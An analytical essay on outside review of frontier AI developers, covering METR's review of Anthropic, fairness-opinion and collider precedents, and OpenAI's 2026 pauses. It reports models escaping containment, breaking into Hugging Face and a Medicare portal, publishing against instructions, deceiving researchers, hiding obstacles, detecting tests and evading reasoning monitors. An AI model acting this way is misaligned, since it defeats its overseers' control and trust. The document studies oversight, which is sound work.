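METR had criticized Anthropic before, in a May review (METR, 2026) of the company's February report. In that report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too crude, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including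 its own tests of the model.

METR's review of Anthropic is a good model for outside assessors because it considers whether the company's conclusion was right separately from whether the company had good grounds for it. Courts make the same distinction when they judge directors by how they prepared for a decision and not by how it turned out. An assessor who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have passed a poor argument.

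### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic was revising the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale while METR finished its work. Zinner compares three versions. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

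The determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. The policy allows this, which is sensible because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is already over. But outsiders have to take the forecast largely on trust, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

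The policy says that after meeting the threshold, Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems, pursue more ambitious security research, and regularly check its models' alignment. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

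METR's review may have influenced the determination, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Anthropic had its own data. The clearest result so far is a franker disclosure to investors, which has some value but doesn't make a model safer.

### The banker's letter

Company boards have used outside assessments in mergers since the 1980s. A fairness opinion is a short letter in which an investment bank says that the price in a deal is fair to stockholders "from a financial point of view". Trans Union's directors approved their merger without one. The court in *Van Gorkom* said they had not needed one, but other boards began buying the letters anyway. *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that 80% of the companies being sold in its sample had got one.

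In a fairness opinion, the bank says only that the price falls within a range it considers fair, not that the price is the best available or that the board should accept it. Bebchuk and Kahan (1989) argued in *Fairness Opinions* that bankers have so much discretion in setting the range that they can usually justify the price managers want.

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on such expert advice, provided they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about the severance package of Disney's former president, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways stockholders can defeat this defense, such as showing that the directors never relied on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it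 was grossly negligent regardless of the expert's advice.

By analogy, a director could cite METR's assessment if someone accused her of ignoring the pace of research at Anthropic. Her defense would be weaker if she relied on an evaluator's opinion that a model would not escape human control, because it is doubtful that anyone is yet an expert on that. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" companies is premature. Section 141(e) also protects only directors, and two officers normally make the final decision on a model at Anthropic.

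The way boards pay their bankers makes the letters less reliable. Suppose a bank receives $1 million for its opinion and another $9 million if the sale goes through. Calling the price unfair would probably cost it $9 million. Boards accept this partly because the same arrangement encourages the bank to find a buyer. The brokerage industry's regulator requires banks to disclose contingent fees in letters that stockholders will see, but the fees remain common.

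### The sale of Rural/Metro

In 2011 the board of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company based in Arizona, sold it to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus for $17.25 a share, on the advice of RBC Capital Markets. A larger ambulance company was for sale at the same time, and RBC hoped its role at Rural/Metro would help it win business financing that purchase. In the last days of the negotiations, RBC also lobbied Warburg for a part in financing the Rural/Metro deal. Meanwhile it was lowering its valuation of Rural/Metro, which made Warburg's price look better.

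The directors did not know about this last round of lobbying. They received RBC's valuation late on the evening they voted, with little time to study it.

Vice Chancellor Laster, who later decided *McRitchie*, ruled in 2014 that the directors had failed to supervise their adviser, RBC, and that RBC had aided their breach of duty. He put the company's fair value at $21.42 a share and ordered RBC to pay $75.8 million before interest. The directors had already settled. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015) and stressed that directors must check whether their advisers have conflicts of interest.

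The Supreme Court disagreed with Laster's description of financial advisers as gatekeepers and considered their role mainly contractual. If the same view applied to AI evaluators, an evaluator hired by a developer would owe its duties to that developer under the contract. People outside the company could not assume that the evaluator was working for them.

METR was in a much better position than RBC because it would not earn more if Anthropic released a model. Commercial evaluators may find it harder to stay independent. An audit firm that hopes to sell consulting services to the same developer next year has a reason to be agreeable, even if its audit fee is fixed.

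### Two colliders and the end of the world

The closest precedent for an outside opinion on the risk of human extinction comes from physics. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Newspapers reported fears that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

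The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), Busza, Jaffe and colleagues argued that accepted theory made a dangerous strangelet extremely unlikely. They added that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, also used evidence from space and put the risk below one in 50 million.

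Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought this was much less reassuring than it sounded. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gave up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed for 60,000. Both figures were upper limits rather than estimates, and the Brookhaven physicists relied mostly on theory. But Kent objected that nobody had decided beforehand how small the risk had to be. Based on a comparison with the rules on radiation, he thought the risk should be no more than about one in a million billion a year.

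Kent also wanted reviewers with no stake in the experiment. One of Brookhaven's four reviewers, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. Four of the five authors who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva that runs it. They were among the people best able to do the physics, but they had also spent years waiting for the collider.

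By then physicists had recognized a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, but one made by a head-on collision between two beams might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) filled the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast black holes yet have survived for a very long time. AI developers have no equivalent evidence, because nothing like a frontier model has existed in nature for billions of years.

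In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who wanted a court to examine the danger of the Large Hadron Collider, sued in Hawaii to stop American participation until the government had done an environmental review. Two courts ruled against them without assessing the physics. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the judge dismissed the case about two weeks after CERN first sent protons around the ring. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control the project, so the law on environmental reviews did not apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiffs' fears were speculative and an American review would not have stopped the European project.

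Eric Johnson, a law professor, argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a judge could have usefully asked how often the relevant theories had changed, whether the reviewers had a stake in the result and whether their institution discouraged doubt, without deciding who was right about black holes. Judges already ask bankers similar questions. This partly answers the worry that judges know too little to review a decision about AI, although someone would still need a legal right to bring the case.

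### When the safety argument is wrong

Even honest, expert reviewers make mistakes, and for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the risk they calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) showed this in *Probing the Improbable*, with the colliders as their main example. The total risk has two parts:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

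Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument contains a serious error, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The total is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure they announced. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possible error. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

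Serious errors do happen in work of this kind. The paper's examples include Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

The result depends mostly on the last number in the sum, which nobody knows. If the argument for the collider's safety had been wrong, the machine might still have been harmless, and a critic can make any experiment look dangerous by choosing a large enough number. But leaving out the second part of the sum amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

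A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. If one flaw in ten affected both arguments, the total risk would be about one in ten million, fifty times higher. A reviewer who uses the developer's own data and methods therefore adds much less assurance than one who uses different data and methods.

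For AI the numbers are less extreme, but the effect is still large. Suppose a developer argues that a release has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.06%, six times what the developer claimed and three times the 0.02% limit that would keep the total risk from fifty releases below 1%. If outside reviewers caught four out of five flawed arguments, and the developer held back those models, the risk of each release that passed would drop to about 0.02%, close to the limit.

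METR found a miscounted survey answer and several weaknesses in the reasoning of a single risk report, so 5% may be too generous to the developer. The review also has no value in this calculation unless the developer actually holds the model back.

### Laws that require or reward outside review

Most developers have decided for themselves whether to allow outside assessments. Illinois was the first state to require them. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. If models keep improving at twice the old rate, an annual audit may often describe systems that the company has already replaced.

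The White House is moving faster but relies on companies' promises. In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before they know those standards.

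If directors knowingly let the company skip an Illinois audit, stockholders could rely on that in an oversight claim. A broken promise under the Accord would help them much less, because the Accord is not binding.

A different approach is to reward developers for accepting strict checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to set and enforce safety standards. Developers that joined one and followed its rules would get a safe harbor from certain lawsuits over harm their models caused, which would give them a reason to join. Private bodies could also update technical standards much faster than legislators can. California's legislature considered a similar bill, SB 813, in 2025.

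But if developers can choose among several assessment bodies, they may pick the most lenient. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the top ratings proved badly wrong. A government could revoke a lax body's license, but it would have to discover the problem in time to prevent harm.

The bargain is also odd when the loss would be irreparable. Nobody could collect damages after such a loss, so protection from lawsuits would not benefit the developer in that case. The safe harbor would, however, take away the right to compensation from people hurt in smaller accidents. That might be worth it for society, but only if the standards reduced catastrophic risk. A safe harbor that a developer lost as soon as it withheld evidence or ignored a warning would be much easier to defend.

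### When an assessment is evidence of care

The best evidence on who should choose and pay assessors comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

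Smoke is easier to measure than deception in an AI system, so AI auditors would have even more room to slant their findings. A developer can't easily create a common fund alone, but it can let a regulator or an outside panel choose its assessor. If it chooses the assessor itself, it should at least agree to a fixed term, so that it can't drop the assessor for being critical.

An assessor's access matters as much as who pays for the assessment. RBC's opinion was unreliable because the bank had a conflict of interest, but an honest assessor with poor access can be wrong too. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, considers monitoring Anthropic's weak point and notes that in scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew long before outsiders did. METR saw far more than an outsider normally would, but it relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. It deserves credit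 for disclosing the check that Anthropic dropped. An assessor should always be able to publish a list of what it asked for and did not get.

Publishing evidence that could help someone build a weapon or speed up the AI race would be reckless. An assessor should still be free to publish its conclusions, its doubts and any dissent within its team, and someone outside the company should review the evidence that is withheld. METR was largely free to publish its conclusions. Until a regulator or a second evaluator checks the redacted evidence, METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic gave experts access to its material, but weaker evidence of what that material showed.

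An adverse finding also has to be able to change the decision. A board that will release on schedule whatever the assessor reports is like the company in the earlier example that waits and learns nothing, which was the worst way of waiting. Kent's advice to agree on the acceptable risk beforehand would help, because a board will find it much harder to explain away a result that exceeds a limit it set six months earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that the board specify who can order a pause and what has to change before work resumes, and that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. If the company could not survive that delay, its directors know in advance that they would be likely to overrule a bad report.

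## OpenAI's decisions to pause, shelve and release models in 2026

A board that commissions an outside review still has to act on bad news. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organizations' systems and escaped environments that should have contained them. The company paused parts of its work several times and cancelled a model it had planned to launch. In November it released a successor and published new safety rules.

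No court has reviewed any of these decisions, so the legal standards apply to them only by analogy. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

### The summer incidents

In May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was letting employees use it on a limited scale. The model sometimes got around its restrictions. Once, it published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on the company's internal chat.

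OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted this bad behavior, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company cut off employees' access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed some earlier tasks with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

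The Hugging Face break-in came to light in July. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company never planned to release the main model involved. In response, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It let each type of work resume only after checking it.

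In June, an agent had also bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company did not notify the Australian authorities until September.

### The August slowdown

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at that level needs strong safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

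Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs gave better evidence that the model would behave well. The main reasons it gave were the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra.

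The company also required stronger isolation from the internet for future work, and automated monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and test in which a highly capable model uses tools. The monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra. A Critical rating therefore required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

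### The September pause

On September 20, a research model that OpenAI had meant to confine to a stored copy of the web reached the live internet during training and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

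OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI would resume work after it confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own defenses to look for others.

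The pause ended on October 1, after OpenAI added barriers at two independent layers. The company did not resume training the model that had escaped, and instead planned a new training run with more work on alignment.

The start date of the wider pause is unclear. In November, OpenAI said it began on September 20. But in its incident report, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places that decision hours after a disclosure on September 25. Other runs may therefore have continued for up to five days after the escape.

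OpenAI also released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, around this time (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company evidently did not see a containment failure in training as a reason to stop selling other models. That may have been right, but it was a separate judgment that needed its own evidence.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. These faults were serious because the model's main selling point was that it could do more without human help.

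OpenAI explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. That phrase doesn't specify how high the bar was or how far the model fell below it. OpenAI had cancelled the release outright, so no condition for resuming applied.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Mowshowitz's review quotes more concerning results from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read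 its reasoning.

Those last two findings weaken the other evidence. If a model behaves well partly because it recognizes a test, its good scores are a less reliable guide to its behavior in real use. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the findings, but an outsider would still want to know why the company thought the model was safe enough despite them.

### Who made the decisions

OpenAI's framework assigns these decisions to its leadership, but in its July and August statements the company uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained the GPT-6.1 cancellation, but that doesn't establish that she made the decision.

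This matters most for the committee, because it can halt a release. If its members saw the GPT-6.1 results and insisted on cancelling the model, OpenAI's unusual structure worked as intended. If executives cancelled it and told the committee afterwards, the decision shows only that those executives were careful in this case.

### The November rules

On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, staff use and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The most detailed news account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

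| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Safety documentation for training runs (still in development) |
| Staff use | The internet, internal chat, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters against dangerous requests, and monitoring | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it |
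| Public release | Customers and their systems | Alignment, filters, and investigation of suspicious use | More safety tests, with outside testing of the most capable models |

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because, by its own account, it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Its researchers also work with models that have not finished safety training, sometimes on a huge scale. In one example OpenAI gives, it set 10,000 agents to work together on a famous mathematics problem. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment so that engineers can find the gaps.

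OpenAI has made less progress on safety cases. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI is honest about this, but it may still train a model when it knows the safety argument is weaker than an aviation regulator would accept.

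The halt system addresses the most obvious failure of September 20. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the model's output if the system breaks down. It doesn't depend on each researcher building a working off switch into her own program.

With such a system, the September run could have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape, instead of about 168: up to 15 minutes to raise the alert, three for a person to respond and 35 seconds to stop the run. Nearly all of the remaining delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so a faster switch would hardly help. An agent that works much faster than a person could also do a lot in 19 minutes.

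### Harm before release

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, the September escape during training, and the unwanted publication during internal work. None of these incidents began with customers using a model, which is the focus of most public argument about AI safety.

That last incident did no damage, but it is a small example of an action that could not be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other researchers had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. If the model had published something dangerous, withdrawing it would have been just as useless.

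*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer whose contact author works at the evaluation group Apollo Research, described a worse possibility. In this scenario, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model, one that hides its real aims, to automate its research or even replace its safety researchers. People could then lose control of AI systems without the company having released anything.

A steward therefore has to decide separately whether to train a model, whether to let staff use it and whether to release it. Before training, she needs to know whether the training environment can contain a model more capable than the last one, even if it behaves badly. Before staff use it, she needs to know what it could change inside the company, including later models and the evidence about their safety. Before release, she also has to consider outsiders who will try to misuse it. Good answers about one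 stage don't settle the others. For example, cancelling GPT-6.1's launch did not in itself stop employees from using it.

Legal protection is also weakest before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with California's law, covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A careless training decision might therefore break no published promise, and stockholders who sued over it could lose for the same reason SolarWinds' stockholders did.

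### Informed decisions and warnings

By the standard of *Van Gorkom*, the September pause looks fairly good. OpenAI stated what it had to learn before resuming and gave itself time to learn it, which is far better than waiting for a fixed period and then carrying on. The GPT-6.1 decision is better still, because test results led the company to give up a launch planned for the following month.

The documented failure came earlier, in the argument for starting the September run. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the internet, though it was right that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The argument is a real example of the flawed safety arguments that Ord and his co-authors warned about, but one failure doesn't show how often OpenAI's arguments are wrong.

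The published results on GPT-6.2 are mixed, and a board could reasonably have approved the model after discussing them carefully. Without minutes or a similar record, an outsider can't tell what OpenAI's decision-makers had read before they approved it, or whether they had that discussion. It would be unfair to treat the lack of a record as proof of carelessness.

OpenAI's response to warnings got much better in one respect, the speed of detection. The Hugging Face incident had gone unrecognized for weeks, but in September the monitoring system caught an escape within 15 minutes. The company had used computing power and accepted delays to achieve this.

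Stopping the run went worse. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the September alert was top-priority, they missed that deadline by about two hours. People may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which would help explain the delay but would not make it much less dangerous.

In all three incidents, models got past their restrictions, during internal use, in testing and then in training. In the *Citigroup* ruling, Chandler thought that earlier trouble of the same type would have counted as a warning. OpenAI's incidents were not quite the same trouble, because each involved a different technical gap, and the company tightened its rules after each one. But by September it could no longer treat an escape as an unexpected kind of event. The late notice to Australia is also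 a documented failure, because the people responsible for the portal could not look for damage they did not know about.

### Rivals and experts

OpenAI does best at acting independently of its rivals. In its August statement, it did not make its pause conditional on other companies pausing, and it reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It was also not waiting for a government to slow everyone equally, since President Trump said in the week of the September pause that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Stopping alone also has a legal advantage, because TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a common slowdown had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

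The excuse that competition prevents developers from pausing is therefore weaker than it was in the spring. OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped some of its most valuable work twice without a deal and was still releasing new models in November. But one stop lasted at most two weeks and the other at most eleven days, so they are little evidence that a company could wait a year and stay competitive.

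Under *Bartlett*, people with special skill are held to a higher standard. OpenAI admitted in its August statement that it had monitoring tools before July but applied them to the work it considered riskiest, not to every training run and test that used tools. It could have monitored more widely, much as Barclays could have asked for monthly accounts. Monitoring everything would have been expensive, though, and a judge would have to decide whether the danger was clear enough at the time to justify it. The danger was arguably clear enough after the incident in which a model published its results without permission.

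Since then, OpenAI has used its expertise more fully. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to advise on the Hugging Face investigation, and it now has its own models attack its containment to find weak points before an accident reveals them.

### Outside review

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own reports on the Hugging Face incident. The reports helped outsiders check OpenAI's account, but only after the break-in was over. The pauses lacked an outsider with a say in when they ended. OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them.

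In November OpenAI began letting four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on site. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The new rules also provide for outside testing of the most capable models before release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over whether to publish an incident.

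### How much the pauses prove

A supporter of OpenAI can fairly say that the company stopped after a warning, whereas Boeing kept its planes flying after the first crash. OpenAI also gave up revenue from a model that customers would have bought, and it published embarrassing details that outsiders might never have found. It told Condon's agency that it expected to "hit pause" again, which suggests that stopping is becoming a normal part of its work.

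Critics can reply that the pauses were short, that OpenAI decided for itself when to end them, and that both pauses in training were reactions to earlier events. The last point is only partly right, because OpenAI slowed work on Astra in response to test results as well as the break-in, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 before any customer had used it. But its containment rules improved mainly after containment had failed.

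Learning from failures this way works only while the failures are mild. Suppose each escape had a one-in-five chance of causing permanent, large-scale harm. A company would still get through three escapes without such harm about half the time (0.8³ is 51%). It would then have better monitoring and a faster off switch, and its employees might well conclude that the system was working. The one-in-five figure is invented and probably far too high for the models of 2026, but the real odds will rise as models become more capable.

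Both sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what OpenAI will do with its next model. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop for a week or two when something has visibly gone wrong, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for months because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident. OpenAI could make a longer pause more credible by setting a limit before its next large training run and letting an outsider decide whether the run has crossed it.
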